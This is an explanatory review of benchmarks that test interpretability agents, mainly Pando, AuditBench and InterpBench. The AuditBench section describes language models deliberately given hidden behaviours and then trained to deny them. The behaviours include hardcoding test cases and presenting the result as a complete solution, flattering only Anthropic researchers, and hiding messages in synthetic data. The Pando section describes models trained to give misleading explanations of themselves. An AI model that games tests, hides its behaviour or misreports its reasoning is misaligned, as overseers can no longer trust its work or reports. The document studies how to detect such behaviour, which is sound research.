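The conditional mutual information term I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation states the whole rule, the answer is already certain, so this term is zero and no tool can improve the best prediction.

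The proof starts from η, the probability that a predictor gives to "yes". The best predictor chooses the more likely answer and is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. A tool can improve on this only by changing η, so the gain in accuracy can't be larger than the average change in η. Pinsker's inequality then limits that average change in terms of the mutual information.

The bound is most useful when the information is zero. It requires only 0.005 nats of new information from a tool (2 × 0.05²) for a gain of five percentage points, and that is less than 1% of the uncertainty in an even yes-or-no question.

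The bound also applies only to ideal predictors. A real language model may fail to use new information, or may do better when a tool repeats something the model could have worked out from the examples. So an improvement in an agent's score doesn't prove the tool supplied new information.

### Ten examples and one tool

For each model, the researchers prepared 100 inputs, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. Every agent receives the same ten of these, chosen at random, along with the model's answers. An agent may also receive the explanations for those ten inputs or the output of one interpretability tool on them.

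GPT-5.1 reads this material and writes a rule in plain English. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to the other 90 inputs. The held-out accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the answers of the model being studied. Because a separate model makes the predictions, GPT-5.1 has to put everything it has learned into the written rule.

The other measure, field F1, ignores thresholds and asks only whether the rule names the right fields. It combines precision and recall, here counted in fields:

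F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

One of the published depth-3 car models uses colour, drivetrain and horsepower. Under the agent's rule, the answer is yes only for white cars with front-wheel drive. The rule included two of the three fields and no irrelevant ones, so its precision is 100%, recall 67% and F1 80%. Its held-out accuracy was 75%.

An invented tree with the same three fields shows how such a rule can be partly right. It has seven tests (one of colour, then two of drivetrain, then four of horsepower) and eight leaves. AWD stands for all-wheel drive.

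| Colour | Drivetrain | Horsepower | Planted rule | "White and FWD" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | FWD | High | Yes | Yes |
| White | FWD | Low | Yes | Yes |
| White | AWD | High | No | No |
| White | AWD | Low | No | No |
| Black | FWD | High | Yes | No |
| Black | FWD | Low | No | No |
| Black | AWD | High | Yes | No |
| Black | AWD | Low | No | No |

The simple rule matches six of the eight leaves, which would also give an accuracy of 75%.

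Ten random cars are too few to determine a tree like this. If every leaf is equally likely, each leaf has a 26% chance of receiving no car, since (7/8)¹⁰ = 0.26. On average, two of the eight leaves stay empty, and the chance that all eight appear is only about 3%. Even an agent that knew the right fields and thresholds would be about 87% accurate if it guessed at the leaves it hadn't seen. Its accuracy would be 97% at depth 2 and 74% at depth 4.

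The agent doesn't know which three fields the rule uses, though. There are 120 ways to choose three fields out of ten, and 58 ways to assign four yeses and four noes to the leaves so that all three fields matter. With one fixed threshold per number field, this gives 6,960 possible rules. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 patterns, so an average pattern fits nearly seven depth-3 rules. Letting the thresholds vary would add many more rules.

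Irrelevant fields can also fit the examples by chance. For the published model whose planted rule uses colour, drivetrain and horsepower, the rule "built in 2004 or earlier" matched eight of the ten examples, as many as the best rule using horsepower alone. A tool that identified the right fields would help a lot.

### What the tools added

The gradient method measures how sensitive the gap between the model's "yes" and "no" scores is to each input word, then adds up the results for each field. Relevance patching (RelP) is similar but uses modified rules for tracing the output back to the input.

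Of the other tools, the logit lens converts the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if that layer were the last. Sparse autoencoders list the active features with automatically written descriptions, and circuit tracing graphs how such features influence one another and the answer.

The table shows held-out accuracy in per cent, averaged over all depths and decision types. The 90% margins of error are about two percentage points for most entries.

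| Evidence in addition to the ten examples | Absent explanations | Misleading explanations | Faithful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |

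Zhong and colleagues give figures about two points higher on their project page, which is what they would get if they counted as correct the ten inputs the agent had already seen.

Faithful explanations raise accuracy by almost nine points, more than any tool. Misleading explanations lower it by about two points, and agents that read them name more of the false fields than expected by chance. When explanations are absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods add roughly three to five points, and RelP does better than the other method in both cases. The remaining tools give no reliable gain over the examples alone, and circuit tracing sometimes does worse.

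How much RelP helps depends on how difficult the rule is. In the absent condition, accuracy on one-field rules is already 94.4% without a tool. RelP raises accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4% at depth 2 and from 64.5% to 70.9% at depth 3. At depth 4, accuracy is only 60.8% with RelP, compared with 57.2% without a tool.

RelP has a much larger effect on field F1. In the absent condition, it raises the average from 61.6% to 78.4%, and the gain grows from 6 points at depth 1 to 23 at depth 4. At depth 4, the rules written with RelP include fewer than half of the relevant fields, but about 81% of the fields they include are correct. Knowing some of the fields doesn't help much with prediction if the agent can't work out how they combine.

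RelP also helps more when there are fewer examples. With three examples, its lead in accuracy was about ten points in both the absent and misleading conditions, and the lead shrank as the number of examples grew towards 50.

A simple search program nearly matches RelP's accuracy in the misleading condition, scoring 78.5% against RelP's 78.7%. It scores 77.1% in the absent condition. The program generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and classifies each new input by a vote among the rest. Zhong and colleagues list gradients beside this program on their code page, but the procedure in the paper uses only the labelled examples.

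So better reasoning about the same ten examples can achieve nearly half of RelP's gain in accuracy in the absent condition and almost all of it in the misleading one. The program has an unfair advantage because it uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4, which GPT-5.1 isn't given. But the program's field F1 is still lower than RelP's, by 10 points in the absent condition and 5 in the misleading one. The evidence that RelP provides useful information from inside the model is therefore stronger for finding the fields than for predicting the answers.

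Results can also vary widely between runs. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran the RelP agent five times on each of two car models. The agent was right every time on a one-field rule, but on a depth-3 rule its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and none of the five answers recovered the full rule. Averaging over 240 models smooths out much of this variation, but a single audit of a single model could go badly wrong. *How to train your model organism* and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) are both mainly about how researchers should train such test models.

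### Why most of the tools didn't help

Zhong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the tools' raw output. For 80 car models without explanation training, they scored the importance of each of the five two-valued fields on each input. The importance score was the field's total score for gradients and RelP, and the score for the field's name for the logit lens. For sparse autoencoders, it came from active features whose descriptions mention the field.

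They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depends on the field, on its value, and on whether the planted rule uses it. Only variation from the last source is direct evidence about the rule. If the importance score is always high for "condition" and low for "colour", an agent can't use it to tell which of them a particular model uses.

| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
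|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features weighted by rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the rarity-weighted features mostly reflect which field the text mentions. Zhong and colleagues describe this as reading the model's representation of the task instead of how it computes the decision. For example, a feature for a car's condition becomes active whenever the text mentions the condition, even if the condition doesn't affect the model's choice. The features ranked by gradient fail differently, because their descriptions almost never mention the fields.

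A second test gives the same result for all ten fields. It measures how often a field gets a higher score in a model that uses it than in one that doesn't. RelP gets this right 90% of the time on average and the gradient method 85%, while the logit lens and the autoencoders are at about 50%, the same as guessing.

This analysis matters because the comparison between agents was somewhat uneven. GPT-5.1 received the gradient and RelP scores already totalled by field, with a note that higher scores make a field more likely to be in the rule, whereas the circuit graphs came as up to 200,000 tokens of text. Poor presentation could have hidden useful evidence, but the low scores in the second test suggest that the logit lens and the autoencoders provided little of it.

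The conclusion about the autoencoders is narrower because their importance scores depend on automatic descriptions. A feature that tracked the decision but had an unrelated description would not count toward the score. The features also come from the original Gemma model, which had no planted rules, so features learned from the fine-tuned models might do better.

The setting also suits gradients, because each field appears as its own few words in the input, and adding up the scores for those words gives a natural importance score for the field. If a model relied on something more diffuse, such as how polite a request sounds, there would be no specific set of words whose scores could be added up.

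### Searching for a better agent

The weak results could also come from poorly designed agents, so Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code try to improve them. Over about 25 hours and for around $600, it wrote and tested 78 versions of an agent, starting from one that combined gradients and the model's explanations. It could test each new version on car models from the absent condition.

Switching to RelP improved results early on. Later gains came from listing simple candidate rules that fit the ten examples, telling GPT-5.1 to check its rule against all of them, and advising it to start with one or two fields. More than 45 attempts failed, including several that used autoencoder features and attention weights.

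| Test models | RelP accuracy | Final agent accuracy | RelP field F1 | Final agent field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| Film and policy models | 79.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| Misleading explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

The gains carried over to models outside the development set, but they are small, and most are within the margins of error. Several of the changes improve how the agent reasons about its examples, as the search program does, but add no new evidence from inside the model. One change, advising the agent to start simple, could also backfire. This final version of the agent settled on "white and FWD", and Zhong and colleagues attribute its omission of horsepower to that advice.

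Noise was also a problem in the search. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next, so Claude Code could easily have mistaken a chance gain for a real improvement. It noticed the variation and moved to a set of 40 models.

### Agents that can't choose their questions

None of the systems that Zhong and colleagues call interpretability agents designs an experiment. The ten inputs are random, and GPT-5.1 writes its rule once and cannot test or revise it. When Claude Code proposed changing the inputs to see how the answers changed, the researchers told it this was not allowed.

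Fixing the inputs makes the comparison between tools fair, because an agent can't do better just by asking better questions. The results also measure the value of different kinds of evidence more than the agent's skill at designing experiments. SAIA's main strength, making new pictures to test its own conclusion, would not help it here. By contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues let agents choose their own prompts when comparing tools on AuditBench.

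Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose its queries as a next step, which could make the better tools more useful. In the invented tree, an agent could take a black car with all-wheel drive and 500 horsepower, reduce the horsepower to 150 and watch the answer change from yes to no. It would then know that horsepower matters, which it might not learn from ten unrelated cars. If RelP had already identified the three relevant fields, eight chosen cars would cover every leaf, and the agent could use its last two queries to narrow down the horsepower threshold.

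## Testing agents on language models with hidden behaviours

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, which has 56 language models and lets agents choose their own questions. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, many of which appear only in particular conversations. For example, models with "contextual optimism" give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Other models express scepticism about AI regulation only when the discussion turns to specific legislation. Others hardcode test cases when given an impossible programming problem, and present the result as a complete solution. A few behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in nearly every reply.

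### Building the 56 models

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on demonstrations of the behaviour in 3,000 conversations designed to bring it out, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about PRISM-4, such as accounts of invented tests in which researchers observed the behaviour. These models show the behaviour when a system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) tells them that they are PRISM-4.

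Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked. In a blog post on the first version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations on 9%. This is another case of the elicitation confounder, since an agent could have succeeded just by asking.

The researchers therefore gave every model a second round of training. An automated questioner drew out admissions of the hidden behaviours, and another language model rewrote the answers to remove them. Half of the models went through ordinary supervised training, using only good examples such as the rewritten answers. The other half were trained with KTO, a method that also uses bad examples, which in this case were the original admissions. KTO reduced the admission rates to about 2% for the document models and 1% for the demonstration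 models. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing admissions gives 56 models.

### An agent with ten guesses

The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its instructions are to identify the planted behaviour, so it doesn't have to establish that one exists. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the model under test, and it keeps a research log and a list of candidate behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, it has to narrow its findings to ten guesses. It succeeds if the LLM judge accepts at least one of them.

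Wrong guesses carry no penalty, so an agent that put flattery on every list would succeed on all four flattery models without learning anything about them. Running the agent on unmodified Llama would show how often its ten guesses include each behaviour when none has been planted, but Sheshadri and colleagues don't report such a test.

The researchers compared 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 that each added one tool. With 16 runs per model, this made 11,648 runs. Seven of the tools are black-box. Three of these change how the agent gets text from the model, and three more are scaffolded versions of the same tools. In these, a separate Haiku model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, the subject model responds to each, and the agent receives the whole batch. The seventh tool provides conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program that the researchers ran on each model beforehand.

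The five white-box tools are:

- sparse autoencoders
- the logit lens
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- honesty steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations to push it towards honest answers
- prefill steering, which pushes the model towards the kind of answer it gives when someone has already written the start of a confession for it

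### What raised the success rate

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three basic sampling tools left that rate almost unchanged, but their scaffolded versions raised it a lot.

| Tool | What it does | Basic version | Scaffolded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model continues a raw text outside the chat format | about 35% | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
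| Prefilling | The agent writes the first words of the model's answer | about 35% | 51.6% |

Some of this gain may come from seeing many more responses. One scaffolded call can return 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each, and none of that text counts towards the agent's limit. An agent with only chat has to write every message itself. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test a scaffolded version of ordinary chat, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of unusual sampling from the benefit of more responses.

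How a model was trained mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document models with supervised training against admissions, but only 22.2% on demonstration models with KTO. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The contrast is clearest for scaffolded text completion, which reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document models. These scores imply an average of only about 31% on the demonstration models. The document models were trained on texts that describe PRISM-4's behaviour in plain words. When such a model continues a raw text, it can write another description, which the agent only has to read. This is a good way to audit a model trained on documents about itself, but it gives little evidence of how the agent would do on a model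 that learned the behaviour in some other way.

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, can also reveal what a model was trained on. With the scaffolded version, agents identified contextual optimism in 15 of 16 runs on a document model and 14 of 16 on a demonstration model. Both models had supervised training against admitting the behaviour. Chat alone rarely worked, because an agent has no particular reason to claim that it works at Anthropic. With user sampling, the models produced users who said they worked there, and the agents then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. The result for the demonstration model is a little surprising, because the training that implanted the behaviour used only the assistant's messages as targets.

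### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, using a fixed set of inputs. In one test, Haiku read the tool's output and made ten guesses straight away. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the correct answer and decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. They then counted the models for which at least 10% of a tool's output was strong evidence.

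Tools that surfaced accurate evidence in these tests often failed to improve the agent's results. This is called the tool-to-agent gap. Part of the gap in the second test comes from hindsight. A feature about competitive programming looks like strong evidence to a judge who already knows that the model hardcodes test cases, but an agent sees it as one item on a long list. The first test is fairer in this respect, because Haiku has to guess without knowing the answer.

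The simplest of the three causes they identify is that agents often don't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never called it. On document models whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably revealed, agents with the basic version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Agents also wasted prefilling by writing openings that the model would probably have produced anyway, instead of ones that would push it to say something unusual.

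Agents also mistake irrelevant tool output for evidence of the planted behaviour. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage and other high-stakes situations, which have little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Their overall success rate was 30.9%. Petri did help with some behaviours. Agents identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but their successes on the animal welfare models fell from 60 to 37. Agents with honesty steering did worse overall, with a success rate of 22.3%. Steered models often falsely claimed to be misaligned, and the agents investigated those claims.

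In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that hardcodes test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. Agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check whether the model's solutions worked on new inputs. Another model becomes far more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

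Scaffolding mostly addresses the first problem, because it does the sampling for the agent. Better filtering could reduce the noise. The third problem depends more on the backbone model, and all of these results come from Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. Rerunning the benchmark with a stronger backbone would show how much of the gap closes.

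### Whether white-box tools helped

White-box tools helped on one of the four groups of models.

| How the behaviour was implanted | Training against admissions | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Supervised | less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

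These figures imply an average success rate of about 35% over all 56 models, the same as for chat alone. Honesty steering lowers that average, and the rate for the other four tools is roughly 38% or 39%. Activation oracles and prefill steering did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little overall.

Gains were larger on some individual behaviours. On a document model with supervised training against admissions, the agent recognised the bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But it recognised the bias in 15 runs with each of two scaffolded black-box tools.

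The design of the tools may have limited their usefulness. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools take no instructions from the agent and return results computed in advance on 50 general prompts. An agent that suspects a bias about regulation can't use them to see the model's activations while the model discusses a particular bill, which is when the relevant features would be most likely to appear.

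Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the tools' settings on 12 models, all of which had supervised training against admitting their hidden behaviours. That alone might make the tools do somewhat worse on KTO models, though the tuning didn't clearly help on demonstration models either.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation-reading tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected responses to a large set of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and investigated each one by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

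The researchers then gave other agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit. Each agent estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by 15 or less. Some agents saw only this text, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description.

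None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change this, and neither did an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. The agents used what the tools returned, but the cases where it helped were offset by cases where it misled them. Both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour nearly always appeared in the tools' output, but the output rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

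Barez and colleagues cite this study for the conclusion that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains, which is broader than the evidence supports. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, and their agent had to judge a hypothesis it was given, whereas an AuditBench agent has to come up with its own. They also barred the agent from editing the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment and seen the answer. The study didn't include the gradient-based methods that gave modest gains in Pando.

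Even so, the AuditBench results point in a similar direction. Karvonen and colleagues say such tools clearly helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models, including AuditBench, perhaps because fine-tuning leaves traces. In the revised AuditBench results, those gains appear mostly in models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against admitting their hidden behaviours.

### Checking that the behaviour is there

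An agent's success rate at finding planted behaviours means little if the models don't actually show them. To check this, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and had a language model score how strongly the behaviour appeared. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than unmodified Llama did. This is a fairly weak test, because a model could pass it and still behave normally most of the time.

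*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on most trigger prompts and clearly more often than an unmodified model. The 13 were smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B, trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. In one test prompt, a hobbyist who trains bird-recognition models on a gaming PC asks whether proposed AI rules would affect them. A language model scored how far the answer opposed regulation.

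The seven models that passed include those for contextual optimism, opposition to AI regulation and hardcoded test cases. The other six were meant to flatter users, defer to them, promote PRISM-4, favour Russian interests, write exploitable reward functions, or hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

A simple formula gives the effect of failed plants on an agent's score. Let f be the share of models in which the planting failed, s the agent's success rate on the rest, and g the rate at which one of its ten guesses matches the record by luck. Then

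measured success = (1 − f) × s + f × g.

With six failed plants out of 13, an agent that found 80% of the real behaviours and guessed 5% of the missing ones would score about 45%. Failed plants also make tools look more alike. If a second tool found 60% of the real behaviours, it would score about 35%, and a true difference of 20 points would shrink to 11. Lucky guesses would also count as discoveries of behaviours the models don't have.

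A weakly planted behaviour causes a milder version of the same problem. If a model shows the behaviour in only 10% of relevant conversations, an agent that runs five such conversations has about a 41% chance of seeing it at least once.

The six failures don't show that nearly half of AuditBench is faulty, because its main results use the larger Llama models and the study's criteria were meant to select clear cases for testing a new auditing method. That method fine-tunes a small share of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and checks whether the model learns it faster than a control does. A model could also fail the criteria because the prompts didn't trigger its behaviour, or because ordinary Qwen already behaves similarly.

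Flattery and self-promotion are the most puzzling cases. Both failed on Qwen, but on the Llama models they were among the behaviours that agents reliably found through chat alone. The planting may have worked better on the larger model. Agents may also tend to guess flattery when testing any chatbot.

Planting a behaviour can also add an unintended one. After their first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that many KTO models continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. The worst model did this in 66.3% of its responses to a set of test prompts. An agent that correctly reported this fault would have been marked wrong against the answer key. About 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user message where the assistant's reply should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The success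 rates given here come from the corrected version.

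## Testing explanations of single components in transformers with known circuits

Pando and AuditBench have answer keys for what a model does, but not for what each attention head or MLP layer contributes, which a test of circuit explanations needs. Researchers have published detailed analyses of a few circuits in ordinary language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues compared an agent's conclusions with six of these analyses and found that the analyses make a poor answer key.

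### Comparing an agent with published circuits

The best known of the six circuits is in GPT-2 Small and handles indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In the published account, some heads detect that John's name appears twice, others make later heads attend less to it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

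Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, the list of components in each circuit, so it only had to explain them. The agent could see which words a head attends to and use the logit lens to turn the head's output into words. It could also patch a head, which means replacing the head's output with its output on a different prompt and measuring how the prediction changes. The agent studied the components one at a time, with about 14 tool calls each, and described their roles. Claude then grouped the components by function.

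For comparison, a one-pass system received results from the same tools on ten prompts and described each component without choosing any experiments. GPT-5 then matched each description from either system to a role in the published account. The agent did about as well as the one-pass system overall, and neither consistently matched the experts.

This could mean that the agent's experiments added little, but the matching is too coarse to tell, because each published account has only two to seven roles. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the published account of this circuit, eight attention heads find the starting year and four MLP layers work out which years come after it. An agent could sort all 12 components into these two roles correctly just by noticing which ones are heads.

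The agent also gets no credit for anything it learns beyond the published account. While studying one of the name mover heads, it tried sentences about companies and concluded that the head works only for people's names. The one-pass system couldn't have checked this, but both systems would get the same grade for a description that matched "name mover".

Some of the published labels are doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, is labeled a "previous-token head", meaning it should attend to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

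In another task, LLaMA-7B reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The published account describes a group of 40 heads as fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 prompts, and only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object in at least half of the prompts. The most consistent head did so in 90% and the least consistent in 2%. The label may still describe what the group does together, but using it as the correct answer for a single head would penalise an agent that described the head accurately.

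### Testing for memorisation

An agent may also know the published answer already. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, with some mistakes. The agent's output gave little sign of this knowledge, because it never mentioned recognising the task while it worked and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms. For the task with the boxes, Claude said it did not know the published circuit but still sketched a similar mechanism.

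To find out whether the agent was using its experiments or its memory, the researchers added noise to the tools' results on the IOI task. They shuffled a copy of each result and mixed it with the original:

result shown to the agent = (1 − λ) × real result + λ × shuffled result.

At λ = 1 the agent sees only shuffled numbers. The accuracy of both the agent and the one-pass system changed little up to λ = 0.7 and fell clearly above that. If the agent were reciting from memory, its accuracy should not have fallen, even at λ = 1.

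The stable part of the curve could be due to memory, but the agent could also have recovered the real pattern from noisy results. Suppose a name mover head gives 0.87 of its attention to the correct name. At λ = 0.7, the correct name still gets about 0.26, while some random word gets about 0.61. If the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the random word changes but the correct name still gets about 0.26, so an agent that compares ten prompts could see the pattern.

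The fall at high noise shows that the results influence the agent's answer. Memory may still contribute, because shuffled results are misleading as well as uninformative, and could lead an agent to abandon an answer it partly remembers. The agent may also use its memory to interpret clear results. Testing on an unpublished circuit would avoid these problems.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

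Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no published answer. It relies on the idea that two heads with the same function should be interchangeable. A head's query and key weights determine where it attends, and its value and output weights determine what it passes on. For heads h₁ and h₂, the researchers swap the first set of weights and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They then do the same with the second set:

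distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD for the query-key swap + √JSD for the value-output swap).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers use 40 prompts for each task.

They use these distances to score how an agent has grouped the heads. Let a be a head's average distance from the others in its group, and b its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), so a positive score means the head is closer to its own group. The table shows the average over all heads.

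| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-pass system's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored well above random ones in every task, which is some evidence that the measure detects shared functions. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published ones. In Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

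The measure covers only attention heads, and it scores how the agent groups them but not how it explains them. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as punctuation heads would receive a perfect score. Heads with little effect on the output may also seem interchangeable, because swapping their weights barely changes the output, whatever their functions. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

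### From a program to a network

The alternative is to build a network around a circuit that researchers have chosen. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made this possible with a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

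Their main example calculates a running fraction: at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x"? In simplified form, the program is:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The second selects the current position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over that selection. For the input "x a c x", the program works as follows.

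| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark for "x" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Running fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To compile the program, Tracr represents it as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates every operation into an MLP block or an attention head and assigns these to layers so that each operation comes after those it depends on. Finally, it gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which all the layers read from and write to, and sets the weights.

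The running-fraction network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. One MLP layer calculates the marks and one attention head calculates the fraction. The network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing, because the two kinds of layer have to alternate.

Networks compiled by Tracr come with an exact answer key, but they are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many features into the same dimensions. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to translate Tracr's weights back into RASP. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its translations behaved the same way as the original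 program. An agent might therefore do well on such networks by learning to recognize patterns that the compiler produces.

### Training an ordinary-looking network around the circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep Tracr's circuits but train new networks to carry them out. They first match each part of the compiled network to a part of the new one that will do the same job. In the running-fraction network, the MLP in layer 0 has to calculate the marks and head 2 in layer 1 the fraction (layers and heads are numbered from zero). The new network also has spare heads, which should do nothing useful.

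Gupta and colleagues use interchange interventions because the calculation could end up anywhere in a network trained only to give correct outputs. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace a component's activation with the one it produces on another input, the source.

Suppose the base is "c x a", which has the running fractions 0, 1/2 and 1/3, and the source is "x x a", which has 1, 1 and 2/3. If the MLP calculates the marks, replacing its activation with the source's should change the output to 1, 1 and 2/3, even though the input is still "c x a". A network that also detected "x" somewhere else would usually fail this test.

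Training combines three losses, or measures of error:

1. The behaviour loss compares the network's ordinary output with the correct one.
2. The interchange loss is Σ Loss(H(b, s, V), N(b, s, π(V))). Here H is the compiled model, N the new network, b the base, s the source, V a variable in the program and π(V) the part of N that should calculate it. The loss is low if both networks respond to the same intervention in the same way.
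3. The strictness loss is Σ Loss(y, N(b, s, U)), where U is a component outside the circuit and y is the correct output for the base. It is low if replacing U's activation leaves the output correct.

Earlier researchers had used only the first two losses. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, components outside the circuit often still affected the output. They call the version with the third loss strict interchange intervention training. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of intervention gave the right result on every validation example. InterpBench has 86 networks, and each typically takes one to eight hours to train on a single graphics card.

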